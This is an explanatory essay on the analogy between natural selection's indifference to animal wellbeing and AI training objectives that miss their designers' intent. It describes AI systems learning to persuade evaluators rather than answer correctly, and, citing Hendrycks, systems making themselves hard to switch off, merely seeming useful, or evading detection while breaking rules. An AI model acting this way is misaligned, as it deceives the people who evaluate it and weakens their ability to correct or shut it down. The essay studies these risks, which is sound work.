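# Evolutionary fitness, individual wellbeing and the analogy with badly chosen training objectives in AI

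## What selection favours, what wellbeing is, and three ways to draw the analogy

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. These traits include feelings. On the usual biological account, animals feel pain and pleasure because ancestors that found injury painful and food pleasant left more descendants than rivals that did not. Selection does not guarantee that an animal will be any happier than reproduction required.

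Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, treat this as a warning. Developers train an AI system to raise a score. If the score doesn't quite measure what they want, the system may do very well by the score and badly by the developers' standards, much as natural selection produced animals that reproduce well and suffer a good deal.

A different evolutionary analogy, better known in the field, concerns whether a trained system's goals match what its training rewarded. It starts from the fact that people use contraception and mostly do not care how many copies of their genes they leave. People often confuse the two analogies because both treat natural selection as the training process. Telling them apart requires a few terms from biology, philosophy and machine learning.

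### Selection and fitness

Darwin used wolves to illustrate natural selection. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and are less likely to starve. Their pups tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread through the population over many generations. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to a few conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses these conditions at length.

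Fitness measures that last difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) equates it with an organism's expected number of offspring. This is different from the actual number, so a fast wolf killed by lightning was still fit.

A simple model makes the idea exact. A gene comes in two versions, and each animal carries two copies of the gene. Let p be the new version's share of all copies in the population and q = 1 − p the old version's share. Let w₂, w₁ and w₀ be the fitness of animals with two, one and no copies of the new version. The new version's share in the next generation is then

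p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

Suppose the new version starts at 10% and that w₂ = 1.10, w₁ = 1.05 and w₀ = 1. After one generation its share is about 10.4%, and it keeps rising until the old version has almost disappeared. Suppose also that the new version works by making hunger more painful, so that its carriers search harder for food. The equation has no term for pain, which affects the outcome only by changing the w's. A gene that produced the same w's by making the search for food enjoyable would spread at the same rate.

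Relatives share genes, so a gene can also spread by making its bearer help them. Under William Hamilton's 1964 rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* gives in simplified form, such help evolves when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the loss to the helper and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so giving up one offspring is a net genetic gain if it lets a sister raise three more, because half of three is greater than one. Inclusive fitness is an organism's own reproduction plus that of its kin weighted by relatedness. When writers on alignment talk about fitness, they usually mean this broader quantity, the expected contribution of gene copies to later generations.

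They also tend to say that selection "optimises" fitness, or "tries" to increase it. This is shorthand, since no one chooses anything. Long-legged wolves just had more pups. Veit (2021) notes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that popular culture pictures "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight defends "trying" as a technical term because no other phrase is as concise. That seems fair as long as the reader can translate it back into literal terms.

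"Optimises" also overstates the result. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as if it had goals (a cactus "defends itself" with spines) and treating the process of selection as if it had them. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha finds the organism version well grounded and the process version often confusing, and concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness. The equation above provides a counterexample. If animals with one copy of each version are the fittest (w₁ is the largest of the three), both versions persist indefinitely, and every generation includes some animals with a less fit combination. Some genes also spread without helping their bearer reproduce, by getting into more than half of its eggs or sperm. So "selection favours fitness" describes a strong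 tendency with exceptions. The argument about happiness needs only that tendency and the absence of a term for how the animal feels.

### Wellbeing

Wellbeing is what is good for someone in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts it with wealth, which is good only as a means to something else. Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* covers the standard objections to each.

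Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked, such as the experience of writing a great novel, for the rest of their lives. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

Desire theorists can explain the refusal. On their view a life goes well when the person gets what they want, and the would-be novelist wants a real novel. Derek Parfit raises a problem for this view. Someone could take a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for it every morning, with free supplies for life. That person would satisfy a great many desires and be no better off. Natural selection also installs desires. If an animal has its wants because they motivate it to act, often getting what it wants does not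 show that its life is good.

Objective list theorists say that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics find this elitist. Some versions derive the list from human nature. If such a version counted raising children as part of human nature, it would imply a smaller gap between wellbeing and fitness than hedonism does.

Nearly all the evidence about evolution and wellbeing concerns pleasure and suffering, the felt part of wellbeing. Mathematical models include a variable for how good the animal feels. Biologists look for signs of distress or contentment. Psychologists ask people how happy or satisfied they are, and according to the encyclopedia, many of them are probably assuming some kind of hedonism, though some explicitly reject it. This evidence is most directly relevant to hedonists, but it should interest everyone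 else too, since few defenders of the other accounts would deny that agony makes a life worse, and it is hard to know what else one could study in a frog or a hen.

### Objectives, rewards and two kinds of misalignment

An AI model such as a chatbot is a very large set of numbers that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts those numbers in many small steps to increase some measured quantity, called the training objective. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to illustrate how an objective can capture only part of an aim. A language model may be trained to predict the next word in a text, but its developers want it to give accurate and helpful information, and better prediction only partly serves that aim.

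Other training works by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function gives the result a numerical score, or reward, and the system shifts towards actions that earned high scores. The training objective is then generally the total reward the system can expect to collect. The pleasures and pains that animals are born with play a similar role. A child who touches a hot stove learns from the pain without having been taught that burns hurt.

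Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they measure a proxy, something else that usually goes along with it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the whole alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training. Much of the field splits the problem in two, following *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

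Outer misalignment occurs when the training objective differs from what the designers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems received feedback on their answers during training. The feedback rewarded persuasiveness, so the systems got better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right but no better at answering correctly.

Inner misalignment is a fault in what the system learned: it ends up pursuing something other than the training objective. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Rewarding the agent for the coin was the right thing to do, but the agent had learned to go to a location. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a similar case, an agent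 that learned to open chests with keys and picked up a taste for collecting keys along the way. (Hubinger and colleagues reserve "inner alignment" for systems that internally search for ways to achieve a goal. Looser usage covers any trained system that acts as though it had the wrong goal, and the looser sense is enough here.)

A quick way to tell inner from outer misalignment is to imagine that training had worked perfectly, so that the system pursued its training objective in every situation. Only outer misalignment would remain, and it might be worse in a more capable system.

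### Three readings

Natural selection can stand in for AI training in at least three ways, depending on who plays which part.

| | Designer | Intention | Training objective | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare reading | An imagined, benevolent designer | The organism's wellbeing | Fitness | The organism |
| Reward reading | Natural selection, spoken of as if it had aims | Fitness | Reward from inherited pleasures and pains | The animal as it learns during its life |
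| Inner reading | Natural selection, spoken of in the same way | Fitness, with no gap between intention and objective | Fitness | A human being, with human desires |

Fitness has a different role in each reading in this table, which explains much of the confusion. In the welfare reading, it is the wrong target. In the reward reading, it is the right target, and pleasure and pain are an imperfect way of steering towards it. In the inner reading, the target is a given, and the question is why people do not aim at it. Hubinger and colleagues use the inner reading, and call it no more than "an evocative analogy". Economists who model happiness have long used the reward reading, in which, as *The pursuit of happiness* explains, evolution is like an employer that sets a worker's tastes to get the most fitness out of the worker.

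The welfare reading resembles an idea from the literature on human enhancement. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on that subject, Bostrom and Sandberg asked why evolution had not already made people better if it was possible to do so. The reference entry *evolution heuristic* lists the possible answers, including "changed tradeoffs" and "value discordance". Changed tradeoffs arise because people now live in an environment very unlike the one in which they evolved. Value discordance arises because selection favours inclusive fitness, while people judge an enhancement by a moral standard such as the welfare of those it affects. In the AI analogy, examples for the reward and inner readings usually depend on changed tradeoffs. The welfare reading corresponds to value discordance, which can occur without any change of environment.

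### Sugar, read three ways

Babies like sweet tastes from birth, and so do other primates, according to *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*. The usual explanation, which Reed and McDaniel (2006) give in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, is that sugar supplies energy and that sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. A liking for sweetness therefore led people to safe calories, mostly in fruit and honey. People later learned to refine sugar, and *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* links the same taste in this new environment to overeating, obesity and diabetes. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that only 9% of children and 19% of adults in the United Kingdom keep within the recommended limit for free sugars. The link between a sweet tooth and obesity is not simple, though, as the title of *Effects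 of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* indicates.

In the reward reading, the fault lies in the rule that makes sweetness pleasant. The rule uses sweetness as a proxy for "safe calories", but it also rewards things that are neither safe nor a source of calories. The clearest example is antifreeze, which contains ethylene glycol, a sweet poison that Reed and McDaniel report accounts for a large share of fatal accidental poisonings in dogs. A dog that drinks antifreeze is doing what its reward function encourages. It has learned nothing wrong, and a better rule would have saved it. The human rule is not especially crude, since the liking for sweetness increases when the body has less glucose available, but it has no way to detect that sugar has been refined.

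On the inner reading, the fault lies in what people want. Someone who knows how taste evolved still wants cake for its own sake. People have even invented sweeteners that provide the taste without the calories that made the desire useful to their ancestors. The reward reading accepts the same facts but treats the inherited liking for sweetness as the objective for a second round of training, the learning an animal does during its life, whereas the inner reading treats it as part of the finished product.

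On the welfare reading, the fault lies in the target itself, and it existed long before refined sugar. A forager living in the environment where the taste for sweetness evolved could have a reward function that tracks fitness perfectly. The forager's desires would then lead to as many surviving children as desires could, but the forager may still have low wellbeing. The pleasure of a ripe fig fades soon after eating, and the craving comes back. *A multilevel selection model for prosocial well-being* describes happiness in general this way, as a "semi-transient reward" for solving problems that mattered to survival and reproduction. If a stronger craving would have led the forager to find more food, and the extra food had meant one more surviving child, selection would have favoured that craving, while someone designing the forager for the forager's own sake would have chosen a milder one.

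The modern diabetes epidemic, the most familiar part of the sugar story, is therefore weak evidence for the welfare reading in particular. It shows the effect of combining an old taste with a new food. It may not even have reduced fitness much, since much of the damage comes after people have had their children. On a strictly hedonist count, the new food also gave people a lot of pleasure.

### The welfare reading as an argument

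Written out, the welfare reading is an argument with five premises.

1. Inherited variants that raise fitness tend to spread, whatever they do to the wellbeing of the organisms that carry them.
2. The capacities for pleasure and suffering are partly inherited, and they affect fitness by changing behaviour.
3. The pattern of feelings that best serves fitness differs from the pattern that would be best for the organism.
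4. In real animals and people the difference is large, so that many of them suffer much more, or enjoy much less, than a benevolent designer would have accepted.
5. AI training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: it pushes up a measured quantity, and whatever else the designers want comes about only so far as it serves that quantity.

When the training objective differs from what the designers intend, training will tend to produce systems that do well on the objective but fall short of that intention, even if training works exactly as it should.

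Premise 1 nearly restates how selection works. In *Evolutionary reasons why suffering prevails in nature* (2023), Animal Ethics supports premise 2 by arguing that good feelings draw animals towards situations that help them survive and reproduce, and bad feelings drive them away from situations that don't.

Premise 3 does not follow from the first two. Even if selection favoured fitness regardless of wellbeing, it could still produce plenty of wellbeing if the happiest animals happened to be the fittest. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the 'How' and 'Why' of Wellbeing* gives some reason to expect an overlap. In its model, good feelings accompany gains in fitness and bad feelings accompany losses, and well-adapted people have more good feelings because their instincts and plans steer them towards those gains. However, Animal Ethics points out that animals feel pleasure and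 pain even if they will never reproduce. Selection can favour a capacity for pain because it helps the few young that survive to breed, even though the many that die early have the same capacity and only suffer from it. Mathematical models and simulations can test whether the feelings that best promote fitness differ from those that are best for the animal, and by how much.

Assessing premise 4 requires observation and a view about what else was biologically possible. If no animal could have survived without roughly the amount of pain that animals now feel, a benevolent designer would have had little reason to object to it. Premise 5, the comparison with AI training, is independent of the rest. The first four could all be true and still be irrelevant to AI developers if training differs from selection in a way that undermines the comparison. Evidence from AI systems alone could also show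 that the conclusion is true, without relying on those four premises.

Calling any of this misalignment is odd, because the word implies an intention that the objective failed to match, and nobody intended organisms to be happy. *Great minds think different* says that natural selection "does not aim to promote human well-being", and strictly speaking it does not aim at anything. The welfare reading therefore requires an imagined designer, and its verdict depends on what that designer wants. A designer who cared about how each animal feels might be appalled by the living world, while one who wanted a great variety of species might be delighted with it.

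AI developers choose an objective, look at the results, and can stop and choose another. The designer imagined in the analogy did none of this, because nobody chose fitness. Evolution therefore provides no evidence about how often well-meaning designers pick a bad objective, or how soon they notice. If the premises hold, it can provide a very long record of what happens to something valuable when the process that shapes it gives it no weight of its own.

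## How alignment writers have used the argument

Biologists made the complaint behind the welfare reading before the field of AI alignment existed. They made it about wasps and gazelles, against people who looked to nature for moral guidance or for signs of a kind creator. Writers on AI and the long-term future took it up in the early 2000s. Most alignment writers who cite evolution today use it for the inner reading instead. Writers now discuss the gap between fitness and wellbeing mainly when they study competition and which kinds of minds, AI systems or ideas will crowd out the rest.

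### The complaint in biology

In 1893 Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, wrote that the human conscience revolted against the "moral indifference" of nature. In 1988 the biologist George Williams thought this phrase too mild and preferred "gross immorality". He thought Huxley's generation had not understood selection well enough to see it as a process for "maximizing short-sighted selfishness". The philosopher Michael Ruse objected in *Response to Williams* that the products of evolution are morally neutral, and that one of them, the human moral sense, is arguably good. His objection matters for the analogy with AI because anyone who calls selection immoral is applying a standard from outside biology, and in the welfare reading the imagined designer supplies that standard.

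In *God's Utility Function*, Dawkins (1995) puts the complaint in terms closer to machine learning. In economics, a utility function is whatever someone is maximising. Dawkins asks the reader to study animals as an engineer would study an unfamiliar machine, and work out what their maker was trying to maximise. A cheetah's legs, teeth and eyes suggest that the maker wanted gazelles to die, while a gazelle's legs suggest that the maker wanted cheetahs to starve. Maximising the survival of DNA explains both, but Dawkins writes that it is "not a recipe for happiness".

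A gene that numbed a gazelle just as a cheetah was about to kill it would spare gazelles a great deal of pain. But it would spread only if numbed gazelles left more copies of their genes than other gazelles did, and a gazelle in a cheetah's jaws has no more young either way. This argument seems right about the moment of death. It applies much less to the rest of a gazelle's life, when pain and pleasure still change what the animal does and selection therefore acts on them.

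Dawkins also gives a different reason to expect misery. Whenever food is plentiful, animals breed until it is scarce again, so starvation always returns. This argument is about animals' circumstances, not how their feelings are designed, so it would apply even to a species with a very cheerful temperament. Selection can also leave a whole population worse off without any suffering. If all the trees in a forest stayed short, each would get as much sunlight as it does now without using energy to grow a tall trunk. But a slightly taller tree would shade its neighbours and leave more seedlings, so the trees end up tall.

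### Three essays from 2007

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on risks from AI, published three essays on biological evolution in November 2007. None discusses how to train an AI system, but alignment writers have borrowed from them ever since.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *An Alien God*, uses the welfare reading. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They will not breed again, so a painless death would not reduce their fitness. A person could make an excellent case for sparing them, but there is "no advocate for the elephants anywhere in the system". Yudkowsky is criticising amateur biologists who think of a kinder design, show that it would not reduce fitness, and conclude that evolution should have produced it. A harmless gene may become common by luck, but selection promotes it only if it causes more copies of itself.

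The elephant case is more troubling than the usual trade-off, in which an animal suffers because suffering helps it survive. A benevolent designer could have spared the elephant without reducing its fitness. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees a basic mistrust of nature in the strand of AI-risk writing that began with Yudkowsky, and a similar mistrust of intelligence on its own.

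The inner reading appears later the same month in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which compares a taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver. The screwdriver's designer meant it to turn screws, but it will not change shape to fit a flat-head screw, because the purpose was in the designer's mind and not in the steel. Taste buds likewise keep responding to sugar whether or not eating it still helps people reproduce. Yudkowsky's own attitude to chocolate also takes no account of fitness. He thinks it tastes good, and that the right response to the harm it does would be to redesign either the chocolate or the human body.

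Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, asks why humans did not evolve to care about fitness directly. People who did would eat because they had worked out that food was necessary for reproduction, and they would never use contraception. Grandmothers would look after the children until illness made them a net burden, and would then kill themselves. Yudkowsky's explanation is that brains that learned from rewards existed for millions of years before any brain could plan far ahead. When planning evolved, the easiest change was to make plans for getting the old rewards. There was never an opportunity for the whole system to be rebuilt around one goal, so humans ended up with "a thousand shards of desire".

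Yudkowsky is glad that selection failed to pass on its own target to people, since the "thousand shards" they value instead include music, play and love of learning. This sits awkwardly with the essay about elephants, which suffer because selection does not optimize for their welfare. Both accounts can be true, but an AI developer who wants to learn from evolution is in the designer's position and so should worry about a system that ends up with a "thousand shards" instead of the intended goal.

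### How the inner reading became the usual one

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave the inner reading a technical vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They called a process such as natural selection a base optimiser, and any optimiser it produces, such as a human, a mesa-optimiser. They also suggested why the two might have different goals. A baby can feel the pain of a stubbed toe but cannot perceive how common its genes are in the population, so a goal based on pain is far easier to specify and act on than a goal about genes.

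Yudkowsky used evolution as evidence, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had offered it as an illustration. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argued that even hard training on an exact, simple objective does not give the trained system that objective, and he cited humans, who do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Its examples include the artificial sweetener sucralose.

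Soares tries to separate two claims that people often conflate. The first is that humans do not maximise fitness, which Soares thinks should be uncontroversial. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served your reproductive success better, and to compensate you for any loss of appeal to potential mates. A fitness maximiser would accept, but most people would refuse. The second claim is that an AI that valued goodness only in the way people value fitness would not create a good future. A natural objection is that people do love their children, so selection came fairly close. Soares answers that parents would still love children who somehow gave up their genomes, and that small differences between goals grow when an agent has the power to push its own goal to an extreme.

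This reading probably won out for two reasons. First, everyone knows that people use contraception, so the argument doesn't need a theory of wellbeing or a view about what elephants feel. Second, it describes a problem with no obvious solution. If developers have chosen the wrong objective, one can at least tell them to choose a better one, but on the inner reading even the right objective may not be enough. Quintin Pope, Kaj Sotala, Jacob Cannell and Carlsmith have all questioned how much human evolution can reveal about AI training.

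### Ev the engineer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes presents the reward reading through an imaginary engineer called Ev, who wants humans to have high inclusive fitness. Ev can design the drives that people are born with, such as hunger, pain and sexual pleasure, but people then learn from experience, and Ev cannot dictate what each of them does. An AI developer who writes a reward function is in much the same position as Ev.

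Ev has to reward behaviour long before its effect on reproduction appears, a difficulty Yudkowsky had described in *Thou Art Godshatter*. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn can store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. No ordinary animal could work that out, so the reward has to come when it eats. Ev has to guess which immediate rewards will go along with reproduction months or years later, and the guess about sugar goes wrong when people learn to make sweets. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky imagines a more careful engineer, who would have made lettuce taste delicious to anyone short of vitamins.

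The story leads the reader to side with fitness. Ev fails when people invent contraception, but would have succeeded by finding a drive that made people miserable and gave them more surviving grandchildren.

### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the gap between fitness and welfare to argue against the assumption that evolution, having produced minds and civilisation, will keep producing things worth having. Both futures he describes involve uploads, which are human minds copied from scanned brains and run on computers.

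In Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect parts taken from different minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more. Uploads begin to rent abilities they used to have themselves, because specialists do the work better and more cheaply. In time they also hire specialists to run their personal lives. Uploads that keep their whole minds are less efficient, and rivals gradually displace them. The resulting economy, which Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society", may be rich and technically brilliant but contain nobody who is conscious.

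The scenario could fail if minds don't work well when split into separate modules. A language module might work well only with the decision-making module that developed alongside it, in which case something like a human mind would remain the most efficient arrangement. Bostrom accepts this possibility but says there is no compelling reason to be confident of it.

In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" future, conscious beings still exist but have lost most of what makes life worthwhile. People enjoy jokes, games, love and art because those tastes helped their ancestors to reproduce. Under other conditions, the fittest workers might be those who do dull, intense work without stopping, and selection would then favour workers who don't want to do anything else.

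Bostrom's explanation of why nothing like this has happened yet starts from the same fact as the inner reading, that people do not try to have as many children as possible. A man who did would donate constantly to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Since people want few children and take a long time to raise them, the economy has grown faster than the population and average incomes have risen. Given enough time under present conditions, selection would favour people who wanted children for their own sake or who disliked contraception. Uploads would also remove the delay of raising children, because a copy is an adult as soon as it exists. A population of uploads could double within days, and income per head would fall to the minimum needed to keep going. At that level, spending on fun would reduce what an upload could spend on making copies.

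Yudkowsky and Soares argue that contraception shows selection failed to control what people want. Bostrom treats it as a temporary gap between human desires and current selection pressures. In his view, this gap makes modern life unusually pleasant, and further selection would tend to close it.

A peacock's tail survives because it advertises the bird's condition, but Bostrom doubts that fun would survive as display in the same way. Much animal display exists to attract mates, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. An auditor could also check an upload's abilities more efficiently than a dance could demonstrate them. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

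Bostrom proposes changing what counts as fit. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, conscious minds until such minds could compete. But a country that did this would grow more slowly, and rivals that didn't would overtake it. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker, could sustain the policy, and concedes that a singleton might become a permanent tyranny.

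### Selection among AI products

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the argument to AI systems that companies and armies choose between. He argues that AI development meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary because developers adapt them to what different users want. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs and imitate their competitors. The copying does not have to be exact, just as ideas can evolve without being copied exactly. Some designs also spread further than others.

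Some traits that no customer asked for would then spread. A firm is more likely to keep an AI system that is entangled in its daily operations than one it can easily switch off, because removing the entangled system would be a nuisance. A system that only seems useful may spread as well as one that is useful. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and may make more money. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

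Hendrycks also argues explicitly that maximising fitness need not maximise the happiness of the evolving species. Evolutionary arms races waste effort and cause suffering, often without leaving either side better off. Hendrycks extends the point to AI systems, which might also suffer in such races, if they can suffer at all.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to satisfy, though. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, vary, inherit features and spread at different rates. Internet Explorer lost users because it was slow, insecure and incompatible with many websites, and Chrome gained them by working better. Users did the selecting, so selection gave them more or less what they wanted. To argue that selection among AIs will harm people, Hendrycks needs the further premise that competition will push firms and governments to hand over decisions and stop checking the results. That may well be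 true, but it is a claim about markets and military rivalry, and it does not follow from Lewontin's conditions.

### Culture and its hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison to culture. Ideas, customs and stories compete for attention, and the paper argues that cultural evolution promotes those that spread best rather than those that help people thrive, just as natural selection promotes reproduction rather than animal welfare. An ideology can therefore grow for a long time while making its believers miserable.

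But they then add that selection often supports wellbeing indirectly, which most users of the analogy leave out. An animal usually needs to be well fed, healthy and free from severe distress to breed. Similarly, recipes, crafts and methods of settling disputes spread through cultures partly because they helped the people who adopted them, and customs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it.

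On this view, what spreads overlaps with what is good for people because culture has always needed human hosts. AI systems that write, pass on and select cultural material could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models, including models from other companies. A few lines of prompting can still turn these models into something like Sydney. The persona did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

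Kulveit and colleagues make the same case about economies, which have needed workers and customers, and about states, which have needed taxpayers and soldiers. They also point out that people can see where their culture is going and try to change it through education, criticism and law, whereas no animal can do that with its genes.

### When selection would favour helping people

If dependence on people has kept culture tolerable, it might do the same for AI systems. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when it would. Their model divides AI systems into lineages, each made up of many running copies, or instances, that share an inherited policy. In every generation an instance either does something useful for people at some cost to itself, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or puts all its resources into producing more instances. A lineage's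 type is f, the share of its instances that help. The other quantities are:

- m, the number of new instances that an unhelpful instance produces in a normal generation;
- c, the fraction of m that an instance gives up by helping;
- p, the chance that a generation brings a shock, such as a hardware failure, that hits the whole lineage;
- h_A and h_H, the number of instances, per existing instance, that the lineage can restore by itself after a shock and that people can restore for it;
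- B, the reward that people give in normal generations, as a fraction of m;
- s, the accuracy with which people target their support. They support a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.

The difference between those two probabilities is r = 2s − 1, which is 0 if people support everyone alike and 1 if they never make a mistake. In a shock generation the lineage multiplies by

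G₁ = h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f·r·h_H

and in a normal generation by

G₂ = m[1 + (1 − s)B + f(rB − c)].

Over many generations, the lineage with the highest p log G₁ + (1 − p) log G₂ comes to outnumber the others. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one near-total loss can wipe out the gains of many good years.

Theorem 1 gives the value of f that selection favours. Suppose first that people do not target their support, so that s = ½ and r = 0. Then f drops out of G₁ and appears in G₂ only in the term −fc. Any help to people slows the lineage's growth, so the favoured share is zero. More generous support does not change this, because it raises h_H and B equally for helpful and unhelpful instances. The result also holds if the help makes humanity richer and better able to maintain AI systems, since competing lineages benefit too without having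 provided the help.

If people do target their support and rB ≥ c, the extra reward at least offsets the cost of helping, and selection favours lineages in which every instance helps. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with r in place of relatedness.

The remaining case is the interesting one. When targeted rewards are too small to cover the cost, some help can still pay as insurance. The favoured share is

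f* = p[1 + (1 − s)B]/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The others subtract what a lineage would get anyway, from people's mistakes and from its own ability to recover.

Suppose that shocks come in 2% of generations, helping reduces an instance's output by 10%, and people give no rewards in normal times. If people target perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself, f* = 0.02/0.10, so a fifth of its instances help. If targeting is 90% accurate, the share falls to about 8%, and below roughly 86% accuracy it is zero. Even with perfect targeting, no instances help once the lineage can restore about a fifth as many instances as people can.

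This mixed strategy depends on instances acting independently. If all the instances in a lineage did the same thing in each generation, the fastest-growing lineage would generally be one that always helped or one that never did. A positive share may still be too small to stop the human population from shrinking. People may also give up targeting, because each person who checks the behaviour of AI systems bears the burden of doing so while everyone shares the benefit.

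The model also measures benefit to humans by population growth, so an AI lineage that helped people multiply but left them miserable would count as aligned. The theorem is about when AI systems would serve human fitness, and it doesn't address the gap between human fitness and wellbeing.

### Possibility, likelihood and mechanism

Bostrom aims to establish a possibility, and says that the essay does not predict either future. A coherent story is enough for that. To refute him, a critic would have to show that conscious, playful minds are bound to remain competitive. Hubinger and colleagues also needed only a possible case when they used human evolution to illustrate a mismatch of goals.

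Yudkowsky and Soares, like Hendrycks, use the argument to draw a conclusion about likelihood. A single evolutionary history can support a high probability of a similar outcome in AI only if training resembles natural selection in the right respects. Hendrycks's forecast also depends on how hard firms and governments compete.

The other arguments describe mechanisms. Byrnes's Ev shows how a reward chosen in advance can miss its designer's aim. Kulveit and colleagues identify something that has kept culture roughly in line with human interests, and argue that AI could plausibly remove it. Lo and Zhao give exact conditions under which selection favours help that disadvantages the helper, though a theorem cannot establish whether people will meet them. Dawkins and Yudkowsky explain why selection does nothing to relieve a dying animal's pain, but they do not work out how much pain or pleasure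 selection would produce in an animal that can still breed.

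## Mathematical models of the feelings that selection would build

Economists have tried to work out which feelings selection would produce in an animal that can still breed. They describe a person by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and assume that the person picks the option with the highest expected number. Most leave the function's origin open, but around 2000 a few theorists began to ask which utility function natural selection would have favoured, and some of them treated utility as a feeling. Their answers are relevant to premise 3 of the welfare reading, that the feelings that best serve fitness differ from those that would be best for the organism.

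### Selection as an employer

The models are based on the principal-agent problem from the theory of the firm. The owner of a business (the principal) knows far less about its daily running than the manager (the agent) does, so the owner cannot dictate every decision and instead writes a contract that makes the manager want high profits. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) credits Kenneth Binmore with applying the idea to evolution. In this mathematical form of the reward reading, natural selection is the principal, the animal is the agent, and pleasures and pains correspond to the manager's pay.

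If the environment stayed the same for long enough, selection would produce roughly the feelings that a principal interested only in fitness would have picked, even though no such principal exists. The theorists solve for this end point directly, without modelling the trial and error that leads to it.

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) identifies two ways in which selection differs from an employer. Selection can shape what the agent likes, whereas an employer cannot change a manager's dislike of hard work. But selection cannot communicate with the agent. Genes can make fat taste good because fatty food has been a good source of energy for a very long time, but they cannot encode where the prey is on a particular morning, which the hunter can see.

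Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, use the example of carrots to explain why selection would work through tastes rather than inborn knowledge. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour the right amount of liking, however complicated the reasons that carrots are good for them. Small random changes would be much less likely to produce a brain born with an understanding of vitamin A.

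### Why not want only children?

If offspring are what count, the simplest contract would reward an animal for offspring and nothing else. Yudkowsky attributed the absence of such animals to the order in which brains evolved. The economists argue instead that such an animal would usually leave fewer young.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An animal that cares only about offspring tries each option once and sticks with whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie. It ends up with B a third of the time. An animal born with a liking for A always chooses A. It can expect 1.67 offspring, against 1.56 for the animal that experiments, and at those rates its line would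 be about twice as numerous after ten generations. An inborn taste draws on the experience of many ancestors, which is far more than one animal can learn from its own few offspring.

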